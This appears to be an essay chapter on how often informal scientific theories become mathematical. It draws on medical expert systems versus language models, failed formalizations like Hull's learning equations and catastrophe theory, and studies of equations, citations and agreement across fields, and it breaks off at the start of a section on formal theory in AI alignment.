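MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. One rule was roughly that if a bacterium is rod-shaped, does not hold a certain stain and grows without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. When two rules of strengths a and b supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as a + b(1 − a), so strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 gave 0.76. When MYCIN's developers rounded these strengths to a coarser scale, the recommended treatment seldom changed, which fits what Dawes found about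 weights.

In a 1979 test, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They found 65 percent of the recommendations by the computer program MYCIN acceptable. The five Stanford faculty members who took the same test scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent. Doctors nevertheless never used MYCIN in routine practice. It covered a narrow subject, and someone had to type in answers to a long series of questions.

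INTERNIST-1 was a computer program designed to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. Its developers, Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers, spent about 15 person-years recording, for each of some 500 diseases, how strongly each finding suggests the disease and how often the disease produces the finding. The program ranked a disease higher if it explained the patient's findings, and lower if it left findings unexplained or if expected findings were missing. In 1982 they tested it on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had 43 confirmed diagnoses in total. INTERNIST-1 found 25 of them, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal found 35.

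INTERNIST-1's developers acknowledged that it could not reason about anatomy or the order in which symptoms appeared, and that it sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong disease. The program had thousands of links between diseases and symptoms but very little information about how one thing in the body causes another. Doctors know a great deal about these mechanisms, and most of that knowledge is expressed in words.

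In 1994 Eta Berner and colleagues tested four diagnostic programs, including a descendant of INTERNIST-1, on 105 hard cases. The programs' lists included the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71 percent of cases, but on average only 19 to 37 percent of the diagnoses on a list were relevant. Each program also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of, though a doctor had to know enough to pick them out from the rest.

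Large language models learn to predict text, including a great many textbooks and case reports, without anyone writing medical rules for them. Further training makes them better at answering questions. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Daniel McDuff and colleagues gave a language model 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and had it list ten possible diagnoses for each. The correct one was on its list 59 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for doctors working without help. That is nearly the same as INTERNIST-1's 25 out of 43, but the comparison favors the older program, because its developers had to translate each case into its vocabulary, while the language model used the text as doctors had written it.

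Later in 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested a system in which a language model had to ask for information and order tests one at a time, as a doctor does. It solved about 80 percent of 304 cases from the same journal. Twenty-one experienced doctors solved about 20 percent, but they could not consult books or colleagues, as they would have with patients like these.

Other comparisons from that year were less favorable to the models. Hirotaka Takita and colleagues combined 83 studies and found an average accuracy of 52 percent, about the same as doctors in general but 16 percentage points below specialists. Mitchell Feldman and colleagues tested DXplain, one of the four programs from 1994, against two language models on 36 cases. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 72 percent of cases and the models in 64 and 58 percent. With so few cases,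 the difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers came from the hospital laboratory that makes DXplain. Both studies mostly cover models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones perform much better. Still, DXplain's performance, after its developers had spent decades adding to its rules, is a reminder that explicit medical rules failed for reasons other than being explicit.

Doctors do not always gain as much as they could from working with a model. In McDuff's study, doctors who used the model had the correct diagnosis on their lists 52 percent of the time, which was better than without it but worse than the model alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined a number of such studies and also found that doctors with AI did not always outperform AI alone. This looks a lot like what Meehl found. Doctors must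 sometimes have dropped a correct answer in front of them. But the paper also reports factual errors in roughly 26 to 36 percent of the documents that doctors wrote with a model, so accepting whatever the model produces would be a bad policy too.

A language model is a very large calculation, so in one sense it is entirely formal, but none of its numbers is a statement about disease from which a person could derive a diagnosis. Its success does not prove that medicine can do without theory, because the text it learned from is full of theory. That text includes germ theory, accounts of how the heart fails, and doctors' reasons for suspecting one disease and not another, nearly all in words. Language models may owe much of their success to these informal theories, just as the formula for Hodgkin's disease relied on what doctors had seen in the biopsies.

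The older programs had one advantage over language models, which is that a doctor who doubted MYCIN's advice could ask for the rule behind it, and a specialist could correct the rule if it was wrong. A language model will also give reasons when asked, but they are generated text, like the diagnosis, and may not be what produced it.

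## How often informal theories become mathematical

The cases so far show that some informal theories become mathematical and others don't, but not how often. *How to Translate a Verbal Theory Into a Formal Model* calls turning verbal theories into formal models "an essential business of a mature science". If that is right, most theories in mature sciences should eventually get a formal version. Checking this requires knowing what share of theories are formalized, but a search found no published figure.

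### What a base rate would require

To calculate a base rate, a researcher would need a list of informal theories chosen without regard to what became of them. A textbook of mathematical biology would be a bad source, because it leaves out the theories that nobody managed to put into equations. A better list would include every theory, however obscure, named in a sample of old journals.

The researcher would also have to choose a level of formalization, which can decide the answer. In *An ontology-based modelling system (OBMS) for representing behaviour change theories*, Hale, Hastings and colleagues (2020) started with 83 theories about why people change their behavior, from an earlier review. They excluded seven, and several members of the team had already dealt with another five in an earlier paper. They rewrote all of the remaining 71 as sets of labeled links that a computer can search,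 such as "intention influences behaviour". By this standard, the rate of formalization is 100 percent. A computer can use the links to find every theory in which intention influences behavior, but because they aren't equations, they can't be used to calculate how much more a person will exercise if their intention doubles in strength.

Hale and colleagues also sent their diagrams to the theories' authors or to other experts. The experts commented on 38 diagrams, and the researchers then changed 36 of them. At least two researchers had worked on each theory, so the original wording must often have been unclear. This is good evidence for Suppes's view that formalization makes people state what they mean, even when it involves no mathematics.

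A base rate also needs a time limit. Darwin published his theory of natural selection in 1859, and Haldane calculated the strength of selection on the peppered moth 65 years later. Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, and geophysicists described the motion of plates with Euler's theorem about 55 years later. Both theories would count as formalized under a 70-year limit but not under a 50-year one. A researcher would have to leave out theories younger than the limit.

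Finally, different people would have to classify the theories in the same way, which is difficult. For *Formal Methods*, an analysis of philosophy papers, two coders judged whether each of 223 papers used any formal methods. They agreed on 85 percent of the papers, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.41.

In *A decade of theory as reflected in Psychological Science (2009–2019)*, McPhetres, Albayrak-Aydemir and colleagues (2021) found 359 theories named in 2,225 articles from a leading psychology journal. Most of the theories appeared in a single article. Nobody has sorted all 359 into formal and informal, but the eleven most frequently mentioned are well known enough to give a rough idea of how they divide. At least four were mathematical from the start, including signal detection theory, which separates how well people detect something from how willing they are to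 say they detected it. Most of the others, such as attachment theory, began in words, and psychologists still use them mainly in words. Mathematical theories are common among the eleven, but hardly any of them began as popular verbal theories that someone later formalized.

### What researchers have counted instead

From 1972 to 1975, Klaus Krickeberg and Bernhelm Booß-Bavnbek led the most ambitious study of how mathematics spreads across the sciences, at the University of Bielefeld in West Germany. Their working group had members from all the university's disciplines, which did not include engineering or medicine. The group read widely, held hearings and interviewed researchers to find out how much mathematics had helped each science advance, and what the group's examples were representative of.

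In a 2009 review, Booß-Bavnbek called this work the first systematic investigation of its kind, as far as he knew, but he did not report what share of theories or fields had become mathematical. The group used "mathematization" for everything from inventing a model to doing routine calculations, so their findings cover different levels of formalization.

Booß-Bavnbek writes that as a science progresses, its problems become more complicated and its data pile up. Researchers then pay more attention to their methods, which "as a rule" leads to mathematics. Weather forecasting is an example. Forecasters used to search an archive for a day with similar weather and assume that the weather would develop the same way. They now calculate forecasts from the physics of heat and moving air, though people still help choose among the results. But he also gives an example of progress without much mathematics.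 In the 1980s, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, apparently by systematically varying the materials they tested. Without counts, it is impossible to say how reliable the rule is.

Castro Torres and Akbaritabar, in *The use of linear models in quantitative research*, later searched the abstracts of about 40 million articles published between 1990 and 2022 for the names of statistical methods. They were looking for linear models, which in the simplest case predict an outcome by adding up weighted factors, as Dawes's formulas did. A little over a fifth of social science abstracts named a statistical method, and almost two-thirds of those named a linear model, so about one in seven social science abstracts mentioned one.

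The share of articles that name a linear model measures statistical analysis, which doesn't require a theory, formal or informal. In medicine, more than 80 percent of the articles that named a method named a linear model, while the share in the natural sciences was much lower. Treating linear models as a sign of maturity would therefore put medicine far ahead of physics. Castro Torres and Akbaritabar worry that heavy use of these models could push aside theories that do not fit them. The epidemic model, for example, would fit badly because new infections depend on the number of susceptible people multiplied by the number of infectious people, so doubling both quadruples new infections.

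Another study, *How localized are computational templates?*, counted formulas in preprints from 2019 and 2020. The researchers extracted 1,656,929 formulas from 334,192 papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, or about 5.0 per paper, and 34,443 formulas from 49,769 papers in the life sciences, or about 0.7 per paper. Both averages are rough because the researchers took at most 20 formulas from any paper, ignored very short ones, and had to recover the life-science formulas from images.

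The researchers then arranged 500,000 of the formulas by similarity and found that similar formulas came from papers on similar subjects only a little more often than expected by chance. Some formulas, including common statistical measures of error, turn up almost everywhere. A biology paper with three formulas may therefore contain a mathematical theory of cells or just a description of the data analysis. The project measures how often people print equations, whether for quantification or for mathematical models.

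*Formal Methods* reports that 69 of 370 philosophy papers from 2005 to 2009 (19 percent) used logic, probability or similar tools, compared with 122 of 539 from 2015 to 2019 (23 percent). The increase was not statistically significant. The share of papers using logic stayed at about 15 percent, while the share using probability and related methods rose from 3 to 9 percent. Papers that used formal tools did not necessarily contain a formal theory.

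In history, quantification has repeatedly come and gone. *The Revival of Quantification* (Ruggles 2021) describes three waves among historians working in the United States. The first began in the early twentieth century and disappeared in the 1940s and 1950s. The second, which included Fogel and Engerman's work on slavery, lasted from the 1960s to the 1980s and ended when many historians turned to the study of culture. A third began in the 2010s. Turchin describes similar cycles in biology and anthropology. These waves are evidence against the idea that fields move steadily toward mathematics, although they mostly concern measurement rather than theory. The findings of a study of history journals would also depend on whether it ended in 1980 or 2000. The shift to mathematics in economics has been much more lasting. *The economic mathematization* (Laera 2018) examined it by sampling three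 journals from the 1950s and the 2010s.

Even Turchin's cliodynamics produces a lot of prose. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* covers 127 works, of which 19 were primarily mathematical, 32 were quantitative, and 42 were theoretical discussions or secondary works such as book reviews.

None of these studies follows individual theories over time. Suppose a field has ten verbal theories and its researchers invent ten mathematical ones about other matters. Half of its theories are now mathematical, and its journals contain many more equations, but nobody has formalized any of the original ten.

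### Formal theories that people gave up

People who argue for formalization naturally mention the attempts that worked. Four well-known attempts in biology, psychology and the social sciences failed, or at least did not work as their inventors had hoped.

The British biologist Joseph Woodger published *The Axiomatic Method in Biology* in 1937. He wrote in the notation of mathematical logic and left a few terms undefined, including "part of", "before in time" and "cell". He used these to define other biological terms and to prove theorems about cell division, inheritance and the development of embryos. Any biologist who had drawn a family tree of cells already knew one of the results, that if every cell except the first comes from exactly one earlier cell, only one line of descent leads from any cell back to the first.

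Most biologists ignored Woodger's axioms, which gave them almost nothing new to test and used notation that few of them could read. One exception was Aristid Lindenmayer, who studied Woodger's work and in 1968 published rules for the growth of chains of cells. Suppose that at each step every cell of type A becomes an A and a B, and every B becomes an A. A single A then grows first into AB, then ABA, then ABAAB. Programmers still use rules like these to draw realistic plants.

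The American psychologist Clark Hull had much more influence than Woodger. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943) he tried to derive the behavior of rats, and eventually of people, from a list of postulates. He thought that each rewarded trial strengthens a habit, but by less and less. If H is the strength of the habit as a share of its maximum, and N is the number of rewarded trials, then

H = 1 − 10^(−aN)

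where a is a constant. If a is 0.03, which is close to a value Hull used, the habit reaches half of its maximum strength after 10 trials and three-quarters after 20. The animal's tendency to respond, E, also depends on a drive D, such as hunger:

E = D × H

Because the equation multiplies the effects of training and hunger, extra training should make more difference to a hungry rat than to a well-fed one. The results of experiments in which rats pressed a bar for food roughly matched this prediction.

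Hull had assumed that a larger reward raises the maximum strength of a habit, so a rat that starts to get more food should speed up gradually. But Leo Crespi found that rats changed their speed within a few trials. Hull then made the size of the reward a separate factor, multiplied by habit strength and drive. The equations had helped expose a mistake, but psychologists also found that their constants depended heavily on the apparatus and procedure, so a value measured in one kind of maze was little help in predicting what rats would do in another. After Hull died in 1952, most psychologists gave up on a single set of equations for all behavior and turned to narrower models. Researchers still use Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model of conditioning, which has a learning curve similar to Hull's.

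Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist at the University of Chicago, published *Mathematical Biophysics* in 1938. One of his main subjects was why cells divide. In a simplified version of his argument, a round cell of radius r produces some substance at a rate q throughout its volume, and the substance diffuses outward. If D measures how easily it diffuses, its concentration at the center exceeds that at the surface by

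qr²/(6D)

Rashevsky thought that differences in concentration produce forces that can pull a cell apart, while surface tension holds it together. Doubling the radius quadruples the difference in concentration but halves the pressure from surface tension. Above some critical size, the cell should therefore become unstable and divide.

When Rashevsky presented this work to biologists in 1934, one of them objected that most cells are not spheres. Rashevsky replied that one has to study simple cases first, which is reasonable and has often worked in physics. A worse problem for the theory was that a fertilized egg divides again and again without growing, so its cells keep dividing as they get smaller. Biologists eventually found, mostly with microscopes and biochemistry, that protein fibers pull the chromosomes apart and a ring of protein pinches an animal cell in two. As with Woodger, the work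 was useful indirectly. In 1943 a journal that Rashevsky had founded published Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's model of nerve cells as logical switches, an ancestor of today's artificial neural networks.

Catastrophe theory differs from the other cases because its mathematics was correct and important. In the 1960s and 1970s the French mathematician René Thom studied systems that settle at the lowest point of a landscape, as a ball does. If the landscape slowly changes shape, the low point may disappear, and the ball suddenly rolls elsewhere. Thom concluded that when no more than four factors control the landscape, there are only seven basic kinds of sudden change.

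The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied one of them, the cusp, to an angry dog. Let x describe the dog's behavior, from flight when it is negative to attack when it is positive. Let a be how far rage exceeds fear, and b how strong the two emotions are together. The dog's behavior satisfies

x³ − bx − a = 0

If b is 3 and a rises slowly from a low value, the dog keeps retreating until a reaches 2. At that point x jumps from −1 to 2, and the dog attacks. If a then falls, the dog does not retreat again until a reaches −2. So a dog that is both frightened and enraged should change its behavior abruptly, and calming it slightly should not reverse the change.

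Zeeman and others used the same equation for stock market crashes and prison riots. In the late 1970s Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler published severe criticisms. Nobody had shown that the behavior of a dog or a prison settles at the minimum of some function, as the theory assumes. Rage and fear had no agreed units, so people could stretch the axes to fit almost any sudden change. Many of the predictions were either obvious without the equation or wrong. Most scientists soon lost interest in these applications. Physicists still use catastrophe theory to explain the bright curves that sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool, because they know the equations that govern light.

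Booß-Bavnbek, following the mathematician Yuri Manin, distinguishes between mathematical models, theories and metaphors. A model describes a range of phenomena, while a theory also connects them to established principles, so that people can check some of its assumptions independently. A metaphor only suggests that something complicated may resemble a mathematical structure. Catastrophe theory was part of a real theory of light but mostly a metaphor for riots, although the equations looked the same in both cases.

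These four attempts also show why a base rate needs a precise definition of success. All four succeeded if formalizing a theory just means writing down a formal version, but none did if specialists also have to adopt that version and keep using it.

### How memory distorts the rate

Anyone who estimates the base rate from remembered examples will probably overestimate it. Suppose scientists formalized 20 out of 100 informal theories, and people remember 80 percent of the formalized theories, because they appear in textbooks, but only 20 percent of the rest. They then remember 16 formalized theories and 16 others, so half of the theories they can think of became mathematical, although the true rate is 20 percent.

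The general rule is simplest in terms of odds. If people remember a share r of the formalized theories and a share s of the others, then

remembered odds = true odds × r/s

In the example, the true odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, and multiplying them by an r/s of 4 makes the remembered odds even. Conversely, if half of the remembered theories became mathematical, the true rate is about 33 percent if r/s is 2 and about 9 percent if r/s is 10. Nobody has measured r/s for scientific theories, so nobody knows how large a correction to make.

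The same forgetting makes attempts at formalization look more successful than they are. Suppose that scientists tried and failed to formalize 10 of the other 80 theories, and that people remember 2 of these failures. The true success rate is 20 out of 30, or 67 percent. But people remember 16 successes and 2 failures, so the rate appears to be 89 percent. The remembered failures may also be unusual. Hull and Thom were famous, but a biologist who spent two years on equations that failed may never have published them.

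The bias can also make the remembered rate too low, which happens when r/s is below 1. Someone who dislikes mathematics in the social sciences, for example, may remember catastrophe theory and forget dozens of modest models that worked.

### Sorting the cases

The table groups the main cases discussed so far by what happened to them. Some belong partly in two groups, and another reader might reasonably move several.

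| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Formal from the start | Newton's theory of gravity; special relativity; Gibbs's phase rule; Fechner's law; Kelvin's theory of the cooling Earth; the comma-free code |
| Replaced by a formal version | why epidemics end; continental drift; Williams's theory of aging; the handicap principle |
| Partly formalized | natural selection; aromaticity; how nerve cells signal; Goldstone's theory of revolutions |
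| Still informal | cell theory; germ theory; the central dogma; ego depletion; the theory of moralizing gods; narrative explanations of decisions |
| Attempted, then abandoned | Herbart's equations for ideas; Hull's equations for learning; Woodger's axioms; Rashevsky's theory of cell division; catastrophe theory of aggression and riots; INTERNIST-1's rules for diagnosis |

The base rate excludes the six theories that were formal from the start, because nobody had to turn them from words into mathematics. Formal versions replaced 4 of the remaining 20, or 20 percent. Including the partly formalized theories brings the total to 8, or 40 percent.

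Both figures depend on debatable choices, and other choices put the share in this sample anywhere from 10 to 57 percent. The formal versions of the handicap principle and of Williams's theory arguably make different claims from the originals. If those two are not counted as full replacements, the number drops to 2 out of 20, or 10 percent. The abandoned attempts, in turn, may be in the table largely because they failed. Leaving them out and counting partial formalization as success gives 8 out of 14, or 57 percent.

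That range is not a reliable estimate for informal theories in general, because all of these cases are well enough known for people to argue about them. A random sample would contain mostly theories that few people have heard of. If people are four times as likely to remember a theory that someone formalized as one that stayed informal, a rate of 40 percent among remembered theories corresponds to a rate of about 14 percent among all theories.

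The table is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. Biology alone has examples of all five outcomes, so a theory's field is not enough to predict whether it will become mathematical. A theory can also stay informal after people try to formalize it. Woodger and Rashevsky both tried to formalize the study of cells, but cell theory has still not become mathematical.

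## What mathematics does for readers and for fields

Suppes expected a shared mathematical language to help people understand work outside their own field. Researchers have since tested how readers react to equations and counted how often scientists cite papers that contain them. Others have compared fields to see whether the more mathematical ones get more consistent or trustworthy results.

### An equation that meant nothing

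Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether people think better of research when it contains meaningless mathematics. He was a mathematician who had moved into social science, where he suspected that people were too much in awe of equations. He paid 200 American adults 50 cents each to judge two abstracts online. All the participants said they had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports. The abstracts came from real papers, one about how islanders in the Torres Strait share food and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers.

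Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract was otherwise about sequential effects. Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. Half saw the equation in the first abstract and half in the second, so a general preference for one abstract would roughly cancel out.

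| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| All | 200 | 4.7 points |

Eriksson assigned the equation at random, so the result is good evidence that the equation itself raised the ratings. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

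The differences between fields are harder to interpret. With only 16 people in medicine, the true effect for that group could be anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 11, so the experiment does not show that doctors are immune. Eriksson also acknowledged that scientists and educators differ in more than their mathematical training. People earning 50 cents for five minutes' work may read less carefully than a journal's reviewers. Still, professionals may show the same deference. Many biologists accepted Grafen's conclusions about the handicap principle although they could not easily check his mathematics.

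### Equations and citations

Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, examined all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998. For each paper, they counted the equations printed on their own lines and the citations by other researchers up to May 2011. The papers averaged 0.43 equations per page, and the highest density was 7.29 per page.

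"Heavy Use of Equations Impedes Communication Among Biologists" (2012) reports that each additional equation per page in a paper's main text was associated with 28 percent fewer citations, after allowing for the paper's length and journal. Among citations from nontheoretical papers, the drop was 35 percent. Theoretical papers did not cite equation-heavy papers less, and they tended to cite long papers more when those papers had many equations. Equations in an appendix were not associated with fewer citations.

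The figure of 28 percent may overstate the effect on a typical paper, because the statistical model lets the effect depend on length. For a paper of n pages, each added equation per page multiplies citations by about

0.72 × 1.02ⁿ

The 28 percent drop therefore applies only to a hypothetical paper with no pages. For a ten-page paper the drop is about 12 percent, though it could well be larger, because the adjustment for length was not statistically significant. The result for appendices is also imprecise, compatible with anything from a 35 percent drop in citations to a 52 percent rise, so appendix equations might reduce citations as much as other equations do.

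Some critics replied that equations may not be what puts readers off. Papers with many equations are usually about theory, and a field biologist may have no use for a theoretical paper however it is written. Fawcett and Higginson had partly anticipated this objection. When they excluded the 402 papers without equations, each additional equation per page in the main text was still associated with 28 percent fewer citations. But a paper with twenty equations is probably more theoretical than a paper with two, so this does not fully rule out the critics' explanation. Moving equations to an appendix does not make a paper less theoretical, so the appendix result would be better evidence if it were more precise. An experimenter could test the explanation by showing some readers a paper with its equations in the text and others the same paper with them in an appendix.

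Nakul Chitnis and Thomas Smith, who build models of malaria, blamed biologists' mathematical training. *Are theoretical results 'Results'?* (2018) makes the related complaint that drawing quantitative conclusions from data takes experience with subjects that biology students very rarely study and physics students study too little. Fawcett and Higginson agreed that better training might help but pointed out that it would take years. They advised theorists to put more explanation between their equations in the meantime. They also warned that moving equations to an appendix can hide assumptions that affect how people should interpret a model.

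If training were the whole explanation, equations should not deter physicists. Physics World's *Do physicists avoid reading papers with lots of equations?* (2016) describes two tests of this. In 2015 Jonathan Kollmer and colleagues found no link between equations and citations in 1,000 papers from *Physical Review Letters*. Fawcett and Higginson then analyzed papers from the same journal and found 6 to 8 percent fewer citations for each added equation per page. This drop is much smaller than in biology, as one would expect if training helps, but physics papers contain far more equations to begin with, so one more per page is a smaller relative change. Kollmer objected that such correlations cannot establish causation. For example, experimenters may outnumber theorists in some areas of physics, which would give experimental papers more people to cite them.

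### Whether people use the models they cite

A citation does not show that anybody has understood a model. In the survey mentioned earlier, which Nakagawa and colleagues date to 2022, *An effective mutualism?* (Servedio 2019) asked theorists to sort the citations that their own papers received from nontheoretical papers. The theorists judged less than half of these citations to be both correct and specific, and 19 percent to be wrong. Each theorist was the only judge of the citations to their own model.

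Servedio's figures also need to be compared with figures for citations of other kinds of papers. In 2015 Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge combined studies of medical journals and found errors in about a quarter of the references checked, around half of them serious. Given that rate, Servedio's 19 percent doesn't clearly show a problem with mathematics.

Servedio suggested that empirical researchers sometimes misunderstand what a model is for. Many models test whether an argument's conclusion follows from its assumptions, rather than predict a measurement. For instance, a model can show that Williams's argument about aging depends on how crowding limits a population, without predicting how fast any particular animal will age. Readers may also mistake a model's simplifying assumptions for claims about nature.

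In a survey that Nakagawa and colleagues cite, 91 percent of theorists and 80 percent of empirical researchers agreed that theory and observation should closely inform each other. *Theory Meets Empiry*, which maps citations in research on sexual selection and on how species form, found less contact than this agreement suggests. Between 54 and 60 percent of citations came from a paper's own category, theoretical or empirical, and only 17 to 23 percent crossed between them. Some of this separation is natural, because theorists building on a model have to cite it. But mathematics seems to have eased communication, as Suppes hoped it would, mainly among people who already use it.

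### Whether physicists' results agree better

Mathematics could still benefit a field whose members find it hard to read. One sign of a mature science is that researchers who measure the same thing get the same answer. Hedges (1987), in *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?*, compared particle physics with psychology on this point, using a statistic that the physicist Raymond Birge had introduced. Suppose k experiments estimate the same quantity. Let Tᵢ be the result of each experiment, Sᵢ its standard error (roughly how far off chance alone is likely to make it), and T the average of all the results, with the more precise ones counting for more. Birge's ratio is

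R = [sum of (Tᵢ − T)²/Sᵢ²]/(k − 1)

If the results differ only by chance, R should be about 1. A larger value means they disagree by more than the experimenters' stated errors can explain.

Hedges compared 13 reviews of particle masses and lifetimes with 13 reviews from psychology and education, on subjects such as sex differences in spatial ability and the effects of school desegregation. The average ratio was 2.11 in physics and 2.09 in psychology, and six of the 13 reviews in each group showed statistically significant disagreement. Physicists usually report better agreement because they leave out some results that are of poor quality or conflict with the rest. Omitting about a third of the physics studies lowered the average to 1.43. Omitting only 4 percent of the psychology studies lowered it to 1.32, though Hedges chose the ones that disagreed most.

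This does not mean that psychologists know their quantities as well as physicists do. Suppose two laboratories measure a metal bar as 1,000.0 and 1,000.4 millimeters long, each with a standard error of 0.1. Each result is two standard errors from the average, so R is 4 + 4, or 8. Now suppose two studies of a therapy find improvements of 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations, each with a standard error of 0.2. Each result is one standard error from the average, so R is 1 + 1, or 2. By this measure the therapy studies agree better, although one found an effect five times as large as the other.

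In reply to this objection, Hedges argued that precision is hard to compare across fields, because many psychological scales have no natural zero. He also showed that physical measurements can be surprisingly inaccurate. A 1961 handbook gave the thermal conductivity of 64 elements, and by 1975 scientists knew that 25 of the values were off by more than 10 percent, one of them by 245 percent. One laboratory measured the same sample of gadolinium twice, two years apart. It claimed to be accurate to within 1 percent each time, but the results differed by up to 500 percent.

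Hedges's sample is a more serious weakness. He chose the psychology reviews partly because he had their data, and he said they might not be typical. Journals' preference for successful studies may also have made the published results in psychology look more consistent than they should. He did show that a mathematical field can be mature and still have a good deal of unexplained disagreement among its experiments.

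Hedges thought physicists respond to such disagreement by looking first for a fault in the experiments, because they trust their theories, whereas psychologists often have no theory they trust as much. He also noted that his reviews did not test theories that predict exact values, where mathematics may matter most.

Meehl (1990) explained why. A theory in physics usually predicts an amount, so more precise measurement makes it harder for a wrong theory to pass a test. A typical theory in psychology predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Suppose two groups differ by a tenth of a standard deviation for reasons unrelated to the theory, and the theory has an even chance of predicting the right direction. With 50 people in each group, a study would find statistically significant support for the theory about 4 percent of the time. With 5,000 in each group, it would do so about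 half the time. Better data therefore make the test easier to pass. This is one of the best reasons to expect mathematical theories to help with psychology's theory crisis, provided they predict amounts that psychologists can measure.

### Positive results across the sciences

Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, compared many more fields. The hierarchy is Comte's old ranking of the sciences, with the physical sciences at the top, biology in the middle and the social sciences at the bottom. Fanelli reasoned that researchers in "softer" fields have more freedom in how they design studies and interpret data, so they should more often find what they expected. He searched 10,837 journals for papers that said they "tested the hypothesis", or used a similar phrase, and recorded whether each of 2,434 papers reported support for its hypothesis.

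Overall, 84 percent of the papers reported a positive result. The share ranged from 70.2 percent in space science (odds of a little over 2 to 1) to 91.5 percent in psychology and psychiatry (about 11 to 1). After Fanelli adjusted for the number of hypotheses a paper tested and for whether its field was pure or applied, the odds of a positive result were about 2.3 times as high in the social sciences as in the physical sciences.

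The ranking had many exceptions. Applied fields showed no trend. Physicists reported positive results more often than ecologists, although physics is much more mathematical. Fanelli also knew which field each paper came from when he classified it. An assistant with only written instructions agreed with him on 18 of 20 papers, which is reassuring, but 20 papers is a small sample. A field can also have many positive results because its hypotheses are true, or because its researchers say "test the hypothesis" mostly when the test succeeds.

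Changes over time raise more doubt about what the measure shows. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* reports a later study by Fanelli, in which the share of positive results among papers that tested a hypothesis rose from 70 percent in 1990 to 86 percent in 2007, while the number of negative results did not fall. The rise equals most of the gap between space science and psychology, and it is hard to believe that science as a whole became so much softer in 17 years. Psychology's own share can also change quickly. It was 40 percent in the studies mentioned earlier that journals accepted in advance, well below the rate in space science, and those psychologists had changed their publishing rules, not their theories.

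Fanelli and Glänzel (*Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, 2013) looked for other signs of agreement in nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines, published around January 2012. They expected papers in fields with more agreement to be shorter, have more authors, cite newer work and share more references with a few closely related papers. Biology did fall between the physical and social sciences on most of these measures.

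Mathematics fit less well. When Fanelli and Glänzel added mathematics and the humanities to the comparison, the number of authors and the newness of references became about a fifth as useful for predicting a field's rank. The humanities should have strengthened both patterns, since their scholars often write alone and cite old books. Mathematics probably weakened them, because mathematicians also tend to work in small groups, and they cite old papers because theorems do not go out of date. These measures may therefore reflect how people in a field work more than how well they agree.

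According to *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, several comparisons by the sociologist Stephen Cole in the early 1980s showed no difference in agreement between harder and softer fields. Some of his evidence came from how reviewers rated grant applications. Cole distinguished between a field's core, the knowledge in its textbooks, and its research frontier. He thought physics had a larger and firmer core than sociology, but that researchers at the frontier disagreed about equally in both. This fits Hedges's results and suggests looking for the benefits of mathematics more in a field's core than in its latest papers.

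### Mathematics or subject matter

Physicists may have a firmer core of knowledge because they use mathematics. Or their subject may be simpler, since electrons, unlike people, are all alike, and that simplicity may make it easier both to use mathematics and to agree. Fanelli and Glänzel favor the explanation from complexity, but they admit that the causes are "far from understood". They had no direct measure of how complex each subject is and no measure of how much mathematics each field uses, so their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

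Economists and sociologists both study people, but economists use much more mathematics. In Fanelli's 2010 data, the odds of a positive result in economics and business were about 5.1 times those in space science, compared with 2.7 times for the general social sciences. The samples were small enough that this difference could be due to chance, and nearly half of the economics papers tested several hypotheses, which complicates the comparison. But the data show no sign that mathematics made economists more willing to report that their hypotheses had failed.

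Fanelli also compared behavioral studies that used similar methods and found that the odds of a positive result were about twice as high in studies of people as in studies of other animals. Researchers who study animal behavior do not generally use much more mathematics than psychologists, so something about studying people probably explains the gap. For example, people can guess what an experimenter hopes to find and act accordingly.

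Mathematics can also be harder for readers to follow in some subjects than in others. Shou and colleagues point out that even the simplest living cell has a great many interacting parts, some of which change within trillionths of a second and others far more slowly. A realistic model of a cell often needs fairly advanced mathematics, which makes it harder for experimental biologists to follow. Verbal reasoning is also least reliable for systems this complex, so the biologists who could gain most from a model may often be the least able to check it.

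## Informal and formal theory in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers work mostly with informal concepts, and they disagree about how much that matters. Some think nobody can make powerful AI safe without exact theories of goals and reasoning. Others doubt that such theories exist, or that anyone will finish them in time to be useful. Researchers have formalized a few alignment concepts and proved theorems about them, and these few results are some evidence about who is right.

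### What MIRI meant by deconfusion

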